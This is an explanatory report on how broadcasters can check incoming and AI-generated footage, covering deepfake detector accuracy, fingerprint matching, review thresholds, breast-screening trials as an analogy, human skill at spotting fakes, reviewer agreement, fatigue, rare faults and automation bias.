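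Interviews and statements to camera look no safer. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested nine detectors on silent five-second clips of one person speaking. They measured how often a detector gave a random fake a higher score than a random real clip, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The detectors did so 76% to 94% of the time on an older collection of fakes, but only 44% to 70% on the new one. All nine were trained on a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces, so the result mainly shows the risk of leaving an old detector in service. Detectors trained on newer data may do better.

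### Matching against known footage

Matching software looks for earlier copies of a clip or photograph by comparing its fingerprint with those in an archive. A fingerprint is a short code that stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas an ordinary hash would change completely. A match can show that footage of "last night's" flood is four years old, or turn up the original of an altered photograph.

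Finding the original can expose edits that classifiers miss. In one example from Yu and colleagues' collection, somebody used AI to erase two parked vehicles from a photograph, and the edited version was submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both pictures. A person comparing the two photographs side by side can spot the missing vehicles quickly.

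Fingerprinting compares whole pictures, so it seldom helps when a hoaxer has copied one building or face into a new scene. Two unrelated pictures can also produce the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person check possible matches. The method can only match pictures in its database, and a clip generated entirely by AI has no original to find there.

### Checking items against editorial rules

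A broadcaster can give a language or vision model an item, the script and the broadcaster's editorial code, and ask it to list possible breaches. This works best for concrete rules. For example, a model can check whether the required label stays on screen for the whole flood shot, or whether the narration gives a different date from the caption. Vaguer rules can produce useless flags of the kind Clearcast's managing director complained about.

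The image tests show how much spotting a fake depends on context. When Yu and colleagues submitted a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, the model Kimi flagged it, partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. GPT accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right. The tests do not measure how well models apply an editorial code.

The general-purpose models flagged about 13 percentage points fewer fakes when the researchers took images that had circulated inside posts or collages and cropped out the captions, logos and other surroundings. The visual detectors flagged 5 points more, probably because the fake filled more of the frame. A newsroom that uses both kinds should give the whole post to the general-purpose model and the cropped picture to the visual detector.

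### Synthetic or misleading

These checks can help establish whether something is synthetic, where it came from and whether it has changed, but they cannot settle whether a particular use of it is misleading or unfair. Yu and colleagues had to separate these questions when they built their collection, because a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story, and even a perfect AI detector would let it through.

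By contrast, a perfect detector would flag the flood shot as AI-generated, but the producer has already disclosed that. The reviewer still has to judge whether the water level is accurate and whether the shot is fair to the owner of the recognisable shop. A vision model could help check the water level by comparing the shot with photographs or witnesses' accounts. Fairness to the owner depends on facts outside the picture and on how viewers will understand the narration.

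The presence of AI in a clip is also becoming less informative, because phones and editing programs now use AI to sharpen or brighten ordinary footage. Young and colleagues expect cosmetic changes to be hard to distinguish from editorial ones. A broadcaster that held back every clip containing any AI would delay a lot of genuine footage.

### Thresholds and deferral

Most of these tools return a score, so someone has to set thresholds, the scores at which an item's treatment changes. With two thresholds, software can clear items that score below 0.1, return those above 0.95 to the producer, and send the uncertain ones in between to people. This arrangement is known as deferral.

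Lowering the first threshold catches more faults and sends more sound items to reviewers. A sensible setting depends on costs. Let *p* be the probability that an item is faulty, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches the fault, *H* the cost of airing it and *k* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

p × r × H > k

Suppose a review costs £10 in staff time, an aired fault costs £5,000 in corrections and lost trust, and reviewers catch 80% of faults. Then it pays to review any item whose chance of being faulty is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.25%. Software should clear an item without human review only if the chance is below that threshold.

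A detector's score of 0.1 rarely means a 10% chance of a fault, because developers often tune detectors on collections in which about half the items are fake, whereas fakes may be rare in a newsroom's queue. Thresholds can also stop working when the material changes. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography software performed well on 115,973 past examinations. But when researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. A broadcaster should expect to recalibrate after a new video generator comes out, and should regularly have people check a sample of the items its software clears.

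### How many faults a screen lets through

The newsroom in the queueing example received 20 items per hour, or 240 over a twelve-hour day. Suppose 12 of them are faulty. If people review everything and catch 80% of the faults, they stop about 10. At 12 minutes per item, the review takes 48 hours of work.

If software screens the items first and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, it sends people about 34 items, 11 faulty and 23 sound, and lets one faulty item through unseen. If people still catch 80% of the faults they are sent, they stop about 9 of the 12. The screen saves roughly 41 hours of work and lets about one more fault onto the air each day.

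Reviewers might use some of the saved time to check each item more carefully. To do as well as reviewing everything, they would have to catch 89% of the faulty items they receive. Even perfect reviewers could stop at most 11 faulty items, because they never see the twelfth.

The loss would be smaller if the software tended to miss the same faults as people. Liang and colleagues found some sign of this. Gemini flagged about half of a comparable mix of fakes, but only about a third of those that had fooled five human reviewers. If the misses do overlap, little is lost by screening, but the most convincing fakes get past both the software and the reviewers.

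A screen that catches 90% is also far better than the detectors in the 2026 tests. The next table uses those tests' results and assumes that all 12 faults are undeclared fakes. For crisis videos, it assumes a typical catch rate of 5%.

| Screen | Items sent to people | Faulty items let through unseen | Faulty items stopped in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, people review everything | 240 | 0 | 10 |
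| Invented screen (flags 90% of faulty and 10% of sound items) | 34 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash on circulating images | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Average visual detector on the same images | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| Average conventional detector on crisis video | 12 | 11 | 0 or 1 |

No newsroom should let the detectors in the last three rows clear footage from outside sources. Even the invented screen is doubtful, because about 0.6% of the 206 items it clears each day are faulty, more than twice the 0.25% at which a review pays for itself. Automatic clearance makes more sense for low-risk classes. If only 0.5% of incoming items were faulty, about 0.06% of the items cleared by the same screen would be faulty, and reviewing them would cost more than it saved. The cleared items would then air without human review, and a broadcaster should not describe that as human oversight.

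### Evidence from breast screening

The best evidence that machine sorting can help people find rare cases comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by software. The software scored each mammogram, sent low-scoring ones to one radiologist and high-scoring ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

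Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the healthy women. An earlier analysis found AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, ecancer reported.

The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. It was 12% lower with AI support, but plausible values ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. This shows that the new procedure was not much worse than the old one on this measure, but doesn't establish that it was better. The trial also tested sorting and highlighting together, so either could have produced the gain in detection.

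The trial's most useful feature for broadcasters is that a radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the software decided only which ones got a second reader. Suppose one person in the newsroom reviews all 240 items, and a second person also reviews the 34 that the hypothetical screen flags. If the second reviewer catches 80% of the faults that the first one misses, together they stop about 11 of the 12 faults with 274 reviews. Having two people review everything would take 480 reviews and stop only slightly more faults.

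Even a mediocre detector is useful in this role. One that performed as Gemini did on circulating images would add only 11 second reviews a day and raise the average number of faults stopped from 9.6 to 10.8. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a fake that convinces one reviewer is more likely to convince the next.

Other parts of the trial apply less well to newsrooms. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, while a newsroom receives video from many kinds of phones and AI generators. Unlike tumours, fakes can be adapted to the software, because the people who make them can test them against a detector until one passes. Young and colleagues therefore recommend giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting how often they can use them, and withholding the exact scores. The Swedish researchers also followed the women for two years, so they could count the cancers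 that screening had missed, whereas a broadcaster may never learn about a fake that nobody recognised.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which software read each mammogram independently and two radiologists judged it without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had picked it out. A newsroom could likewise hide the detector's score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, so that a reassuring score does not lead the reviewer to look less carefully.

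## How accurately and consistently reviewers judge

Hiding a detector's score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement helps only if the reviewer judges well without help. The reviewer has to judge both whether the material is authentic and whether airing it in this programme would be accurate, fair and not misleading.

Researchers can test how well people judge authenticity by showing them clips of known origin and counting the mistakes. There is seldom a known right answer about whether an item is fair, so researchers can usually measure only how often reviewers reach the same decision about it. This is a weaker test because reviewers who agree may both be wrong.

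### Spotting fakes by eye

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They searched for studies in 2024, so the fakes came from older generators than today's. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

| Material | Correct answers | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
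| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |
| All | 56% | 49–62% |

Guessing would score 50%, which falls inside every range. In experiments that gave people help, such as training or AI support, the average rose to 65%. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found similar accuracy for still pictures of faces, with 56% overall and 62% with help. People recognised real faces more reliably than fake ones. Movement may help people spot fakes, since participants in a study described in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) could not identify fake still faces but did better than software on fake videos.

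Experiments with newer generators give similar scores. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half of the clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and participants classified 62.5% of all the clips correctly. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reported that 165 users averaged only 54% on deliberately difficult still images, although they spent about seven seconds on each.

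Accuracy varies widely between kinds of clip, which these averages don't show. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people with no professional experience of video or AI. Viewers spotted 79% of the AI clips that animated a still photograph, but only 43% of those generated from a written description alone. They also mistook real nature footage for AI about half the time, so reviewers may have similar trouble judging footage of a river in flood.

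Radio reviewers have only sound to judge by. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, cited by Sarfraz and colleagues, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

A newsroom cannot identify its best reviewers by asking people how well they judge. Xue and colleagues asked participants to predict their scores, and the average prediction was almost exactly right. But participants overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points, and those who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident on every measure. A short test on clips with known answers would be a better way to choose reviewers.

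### Professionals and training

Professional experience helps less than one might hope in telling real images from AI-generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts had unlimited time per image and scored 72%. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which most of the images came.

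An expert then trained the analysts for 30 minutes, showing them 50 generated images and seven real ones and pointing out typical flaws, such as waxy skin, garbled lettering and impossible shadows. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 15, mostly because the analysts became less likely to call real photographs fake. The gain on generated images was 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

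That kind of gain is still valuable in a newsroom, where most incoming pictures are real. Before training, the analysts recognised roughly 78% of generated images and wrongly doubted 33% of real ones. If 200 pictures included ten fakes, they would catch about eight of the fakes and delay 63 real photographs. Training would reduce the number of real photographs delayed to about 36.

The improvement may not last, because the analysts took the second test immediately after the training, in 2024, and newer generators make fewer of the mistakes the analysts learned to look for. It was also largest for portraits, with no clear gain on group scenes, which are closer to news pictures. Kamali and colleagues also describe an earlier course that improved detection of fake faces by nearly 20 points but made people 5 points worse at recognising real ones.

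Reviewers can also be too suspicious, which keeps real eyewitness footage off the air. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether pictures and videos are real. The forum was right on 72% of 285 posts with known answers. It labeled 55 of 166 real items as AI-generated and missed 24 of 119 generated ones. Over the year, it became more likely to reject real items.

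### Checking where material came from

Visual flaws are unreliable evidence because they disappear as generators improve. In GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for investigative journalists, the verification trainer Henk van Ess recalls an experienced fact-checker who declared a generated image authentic because a hand in it had five fingers. A normal hand was never good evidence that an image was real, even when extra fingers were a good sign of a fake.

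Verification specialists therefore put more weight on who first published the material, where and when it was recorded, and whether other evidence supports those details. Poynter (2026) lists Van Ess's questions for reporters, which begin with where an item first appeared and whether the weather, light and shadows match the claimed time and place.

In June 2025 the New York Times, the BBC and Germany's ARD were among the outlets that showed or cited six seconds of apparent security camera footage of an Israeli strike on the gate of Evin prison in Tehran. The strike was real and the gate looked right, but DW's *Fact check* (2025) concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, said that heavy compression made the video hard to analyse, but he thought it more likely that somebody had animated an old photograph. Viewers in the *Synthetic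 Realities* experiment spotted that kind of fake most easily, but they watched clean high-definition copies.

The best evidence from outside the clip was a photograph of the gate, online since 2023, that showed the same missing tiles and leafless shrubs, although shrubs in Tehran have leaves in June. ABC News reported that the forensics company GetReal matched the photograph to the video's first frame and traced the earliest upload to a Telegram channel.

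Checking where an image came from can still work after developers fix generators' mistakes with hands and lettering, because a hoaxer cannot easily remove a photograph that has been online for years. Origin checks also expose footage with a false caption, which may have no visual flaws. When a video of women in niqabs circulated as a London street scene, fact-checkers began with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and eventually placed the scene in Java, according to Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025). A colleague can also repeat such a search, which makes it easier to check than a feeling that the light looks odd.

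People seldom start with an item's source. On the Reddit forum, 70% of the comments that gave reasons cited something visible or audible in the item, and only 4% cited a search for its source. Sources appeared in 21% of the automated summaries of the forum's discussions. Elmas takes the difference as a sign that groups give good evidence more weight, though the comparison is rough because the forum's rules discourage people from revealing answers in some threads.

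Pictures from a trusted supplier still need their origin checked. In March 2026 several European newsrooms discovered that they had published AI-generated or manipulated pictures of Iran from the agency SalamPix. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, describe how the pictures passed through the French agency Abaca Press to other agencies, and from there to Der Spiegel. DW and RTL's Dutch news service had also used SalamPix pictures. Some had obvious flaws, including nonsense lettering and mismatched shoes, so a careful look would have helped. But DW receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day, and checking each for one minute would take about 290 people working eight-hour shifts, so only the pictures an editor selects can get that attention.

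An origin check can match the buildings in a clip to a real street, which shows that the event could have happened there, but the clip may still be a fake of a real event. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS describe a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*. Fact-checkers matched the location and declared the video genuine, while specialists using AI detection tools found signs of manipulation. Nobody disputes that the strike happened, but whether the video is genuine remains unresolved.

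Search results need the same care as fingerprint matches. *EviScene* (2026) instructs its image-checking system to treat a similar-looking picture as an unverified lead and an empty search as inconclusive. Careless searching can backfire. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which searching online to check false stories could make people more likely to believe them. The case for origin checks rests more on their logic and on episodes like Evin than on controlled trials.

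### Why competent editors disagree

The producer has disclosed how she made the flood shot, so the reviewer only has to decide whether it is fit to air. Two experienced editors may disagree about that even if they agree that the water is slightly too deep and that the narration mentions a reconstruction. One may pass the shot because he expects viewers to understand it as an impression of the night, while the other may reject it because many viewers will be half listening and could miss the mention of a reconstruction.

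The two editors disagree because they are predicting how an audience will react, and one worries more about losing a useful shot while the other worries more about deceiving somebody. Neither has misread the rules. The press code that IPSO enforces forbids "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information", but measuring the water's depth can't show when a picture becomes misleading.

Missing context adds to the disagreement. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), a study of harmful videos, one reviewer took a clip for parody and another found it indistinguishable from serious hate speech. Even ordinary viewers seem to differ more about meaning than appearance. Yang and colleagues collected ratings of Xinhua's generated images, and the scores for whether the action, setting and cultural symbols fitted together varied about twice as much as those for visual consistency.

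Reviewers' jobs also affect their judgments. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared professional moderators with 863 registered users who judged real comments from an American publisher's site. The users would have published about two-thirds of the uncivil comments, and their choices were closer to those of the site's AI system than to the professionals'. The widest gaps were over hate speech. Barnoy argues against treating professionals as a neutral standard, because they have to apply a policy and answer for the result. A broadcaster's reviewer may similarly be stricter than the audience for good reason.

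### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of consistency is the percentage of items on which two reviewers agree, but it overstates their consistency when most items are sound. If two reviewers each examine the same 100 items and reject ten, they agree on 80 even when they have no rejections in common.

| | B rejects | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
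| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 items. But two people who each rejected one item in ten at random would both reject 1% and both pass 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers have filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The score is low because, as the table shows, both reviewers rejected only five of the 15 items that at least one of them rejected. If A rejected a producer's shot, B was as likely to pass it as to reject it.

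Kappa depends heavily on how common rejections are. If both reviewers had rejected half of the items and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets when asked whether each was a scam, but kappa averaged only 0.25, partly because scams were rare. Faults should also be rare in a broadcaster's queue, so the broadcaster should report kappa alongside the number of items that both reviewers rejected and the number that only one did.

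Researchers disagree about what counts as a good score. Klaus Krippendorff developed a similar measure, alpha, that works for any number of reviewers. He recommended a score of at least 0.80, or 0.66 for tentative conclusions, according to *PoliTok-DE* (2025). On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The three people who labelled misleading video titles and thumbnails for *YTClickbait21K* (2026) averaged 0.65, which is "substantial" on that scale but slightly below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

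### How often reviewers agree in practice

Broadcasters seldom publish figures on how accurately or consistently their reviewers judge, so the best evidence comes from studies of people who label or moderate online content. In *MetaHarm* (2025), trained experts judged YouTube videos. The task in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) is closer to a broadcaster's, because coders labelled AI-generated and deepfake posts using criteria based on EU law.

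| Work | Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaHarm* | Harmful or harmless video | 88% | not given |
| *MetaHarm* | Type of harm | varies by type | 0.76 |
| *Drowning in AI Slop* | Main AI or deepfake label, later posts | 83% | 0.68 |
| *YTClickbait21K* | Clickbait or not | not given | 0.65 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Hateful, offensive or neutral tweet | not given | 0.50 |

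Reviewers agreed least when they had to interpret what someone meant. In *MetaHarm*, the experts agreed 87% of the time on addictive harms but only 59% on hate and harassment.

Working moderators overrule one another too. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because *The Gray Area* counts a case as disputed only if more than one moderator acted on it. Most newsroom approvals are also decided by one person, so nobody knows whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

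### Criteria and calibration

Written criteria should help most when they break a broad question into narrower ones. The coders for *Drowning in AI Slop* used a codebook with examples and decision rules. On the first 50 posts, their agreement ranged from 82% to 98% on individual criteria but was 74% on the main label. For the flood shot, a broadcaster could ask whether the water level matches witnesses' accounts, whether viewers might mistake the shot for real footage, and whether it shows an identifiable person or business in a false light. If editors still disagree, they can see which question they disagree on.

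The coders' agreement on the main label rose to 83% in the next batch of 453 posts. Practice with the codebook may have contributed, but so may the change from three coders to two.

Examples seem to matter as much as rules. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which a text-only checklist of visual clues did not significantly improve people's detection of fakes. Reviewers would probably find a rule against "misleading reconstructions" just as hard to apply without seeing a few shots the broadcaster had approved and a few it had rejected, with the reasons for each decision.

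Reviewers disagree on some items even when the criteria are good. *PoliTok-DE* reports that agreement on whether political TikToks expressed intolerance stayed below 0.66, although the team revised its codebook and repeatedly discussed difficult cases. The paper attributes this to meanings that arise when picture, sound and text are combined, as they are in television items.

In a calibration session, reviewers judge the same items alone and then compare their answers. This can uncover mistakes that nobody would notice in ordinary work. *PAM* (2025) describes a 20-item trial run in which people rated chatbot replies for compliance with a policy. Some gave credit for general quality instead, and some marked replies down because the user's question was badly written. A picture editor could make the first mistake by approving a flood shot because it is beautifully lit. Reviews in that study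 averaged five minutes per item, so 20 items would take each reviewer less than two hours.

### Double review and referral

In independent double review, two people judge an item without seeing each other's decision. Two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky this way for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 by discussion, which also led them to clarify the guidelines, and a third person decided the other ten. They also disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated, but on none in a separate set chosen as safe. Double review is therefore most useful for difficult items.

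The two reviewers in the kappa example disagree on 10 items in every 100, and a third person would have to decide those. The alternatives are crude. Stopping an item only if both reviewers reject it would stop 5 in every 100, while stopping it if either rejects it would stop 15.

Accuracy also depends on which items the second reviewer sees. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, a second person checked only the videos that the first had flagged as harmful. This reduces false alarms and saves work, but it cannot catch harmful videos that the first reviewer missed. In the kappa example, if A reviewed first, the five items that only B would have rejected would be broadcast. A broadcaster more worried about misses should send the second reviewer some of the items that the first has passed.

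Additional reviewers also help less if they share the same bias. People who gave reasons on the Reddit forum were right about 66% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 73% of the time. On the 20 posts with exactly three such comments, the majority was right only 45% of the time, mostly because commenters wrongly called real items AI. The majority was right on 85% of posts with four or more such comments, but there were only 27 of these posts. These samples are too small to justify recommending a particular panel size, but the results do suggest choosing reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes, such as a verification specialist and a reporter who knows the town, and keeping their first judgements separate.

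### Consistency and sound judgement

Experienced editors may object that measuring agreement rewards conformity. Barnoy lists consistency and contextual discretion among the values that moderators have to trade off. A reviewer who grew up in a flooded town might correctly reject a shot of it that every colleague would pass. If managers judge staff by their agreement scores, that reviewer will learn to predict what colleagues would say, and kappa could rise while more faults are broadcast. If the shared criteria are wrong, everyone will make the same error.

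Reviewers can share questions and standards of evidence without agreeing on every verdict. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how AI models apply moderation rules, used calibration to establish when the evidence supports a rule and when it leaves a case undecided. The calibration was explicitly not intended to force agreement on ambiguous cases. Annotators referred a case onward if they would have had to guess someone's intentions to decide it. A newsroom can likewise record dissent, measure agreement before any discussion, and use low agreement scores to find unclear rules rather than weak reviewers.

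Consistency also matters for fairness to producers. If one reviewer would have approved half of what another rejects, approval depends as much on the luck of who is on shift as on editorial judgment.

The reply is weaker close to transmission, when somebody must decide whether to air an ambiguous shot. A broadcaster can set a rule for this in advance. For instance, if two reviewers cannot agree whether viewers would mistake the flood shot for real footage, the programme could use the producer's fallback still photograph.

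## Fatigue, rare faults and trust in the machine's verdict

Experiments on spotting fakes are usually short, and often about half the clips are fake. A broadcaster's reviewer works for hours, sees few faults and may have a software verdict on screen beside each item. Each of these conditions makes people miss more faults, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

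### Attention over a shift

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. To find out how long a shift should be, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a plain white face, one step per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

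Detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on sustained attention written with tank crews in mind. Later studies mostly found that the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it came in the first 15.

The half-hour break restored performance completely. Performance also rose sharply when Mackworth's participants got a telephone message an hour in encouraging them to try harder, probably because the call interrupted the watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), which reviews 75 years of this research, reports that interruptions and feedback helped, but urging people to be attentive did not.

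These results apply only partly to review. A skip on the clock is gone in a second, whereas a file remains available to the reviewer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical screening, where experts look at an image until they choose to move on. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 vigilance studies and found that the decline was small for stationary signals. It was larger for moving ones, which he attributed to tired eyes. Some experiments with complex displays found almost no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

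The clock test is therefore a good guide to watching a live feed or an hour-long programme in real time, but a weaker guide to checking the producer's twelve-second flood shot, which the reviewer can replay.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A tired reviewer may see less, may want stronger evidence before flagging anything, or may stop looking for a while. Signal detection theory tries to separate the first two by combining H, the share of faults the reviewer catches, with F, the share of sound items the reviewer wrongly flags:

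d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling faulty items from sound ones. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Sound items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| More cautious about flagging | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Not looking at a quarter of the items | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 |

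A cautious reviewer can still tell the items apart as well as before, and so can an inattentive one when looking. But inattention still lowers d′, the measure of that ability, so lapses are easy to mistake for a real decline in it. *The vigilance decrement* warns that both lapses and very low false-alarm rates have probably misled researchers in this way. A newsroom manager can ask a cautious reviewer to flag more items, which will also produce more false alarms, but an inattentive reviewer needs a break.

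Comparable measurements of people who review video for a living are hard to find. It is also unclear how much distressing footage affects their accuracy, because the vigilance experiments used only neutral signals such as lights, radar blips and clock hands. Distressing footage could plausibly reduce it, since a reviewer who looks away from a body, or plays the clip once instead of three times, is less likely to notice that a building in the background changes shape.

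### When faults are rare

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in a simulated baggage check and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

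Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which professionals missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of cases where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even wider gap in a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item.

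| Task | Missed when rare | Missed when common |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated baggage check | 30% (target in 1% of bags) | 7% (target in 50% of bags) |
| Breast screening | 30% (normal clinical work) | 12% (about half of cases positive) |
| Illegal items in a game | 73% (each kind under 0.15%) | 8% (each kind over 1%) |

The game is especially relevant to broadcasters because it counts each kind of target separately. Players often found common items but still missed unusual ones. A reviewer who catches missing labels every day may also miss the month's only fabricated scene. In another of Wolfe's experiments, searching for a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. Frequent targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one.

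Some of these misses happen because the reviewer presses the wrong button by mistake. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their answers. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite later work in which being able to correct answers did not help with difficult searches. Checking news footage is usually a difficult search, so an undo button is worth having but will not solve the problem.

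Boredom may explain much of the rest. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured letter T. The letter appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. If this is right, breaks might help reviewers catch rare faults as well as cope with long shifts. But the finding relies on people's own reports of their attention, and the task was duller than most newsroom work.

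Trying harder seems to do little to help people find rare things. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search for them, even when they know a miss would be serious.

A better generator can therefore make the reviewer miss a larger share of faults. Suppose a newsroom reviews 200 generated items a day, and Wolfe's miss rates apply. With a poor generator, 100 items are faulty and the reviewer misses seven. With a much better one, two are faulty and the reviewer misses 0.6 on average. Faults have fallen fifty-fold, but those that reach the air have fallen only about twelvefold. The audience is still far better off with the new generator. But the reviewer now misses 30% of faults, up from 7%, and a manager who remembers the old rate will trust the check too much.

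Automated screening has the same effect if it removes faulty items before anyone sees them. If software removes half of the faults, fewer will reach the audience unless the reviewer's miss rate on the rest at least doubles. That is possible, since the remaining faults are rarer and probably harder to spot.

A screen that sends people only the suspicious items makes faults more common among the items they review. In the earlier invented example, the screen sent on 34 items, 11 of them faulty, so about one in three items the reviewer saw would have a fault. Reviewers will probably stay more alert when faults are this frequent.

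### Accepting the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by rejecting a genuine eyewitness clip because a detector labelled it fake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag.

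*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated task properly while doing others. It attributes both largely to where people direct their attention. A reviewer who trusts the detector looks at other things and misses evidence that it is wrong. Both problems affected novices, experts and teams. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Telling staff to treat the detector's score with caution is therefore a weak safeguard.

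Recent experiments with AI find the same bias, to varying degrees. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are fairly low, but everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the more worrying kind when an automated screen has marked a fake as clean.

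In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), crowdworkers who checked labels suggested by AI were less likely to fix a wrong label if the correction took extra work. Performance-based pay did not improve their results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the number of participants as 2,784 and adds that people with a more favourable view of AI also made fewer corrections.

Many review systems probably make it easier to pass a shot than to reject it. A reviewer can pass the flood shot with one click, but rejecting it may require writing an explanation, telephoning the producer and finding something else to fill twelve seconds. *Bias in the Loop* recommends making the workload the same whichever answer is right. A broadcaster could require a short written reason for every decision, including a pass.

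*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes earlier evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias as mixed. Findings on first impressions also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, but in *Bias in the Loop* the error rate on the first few screens made no clear difference.

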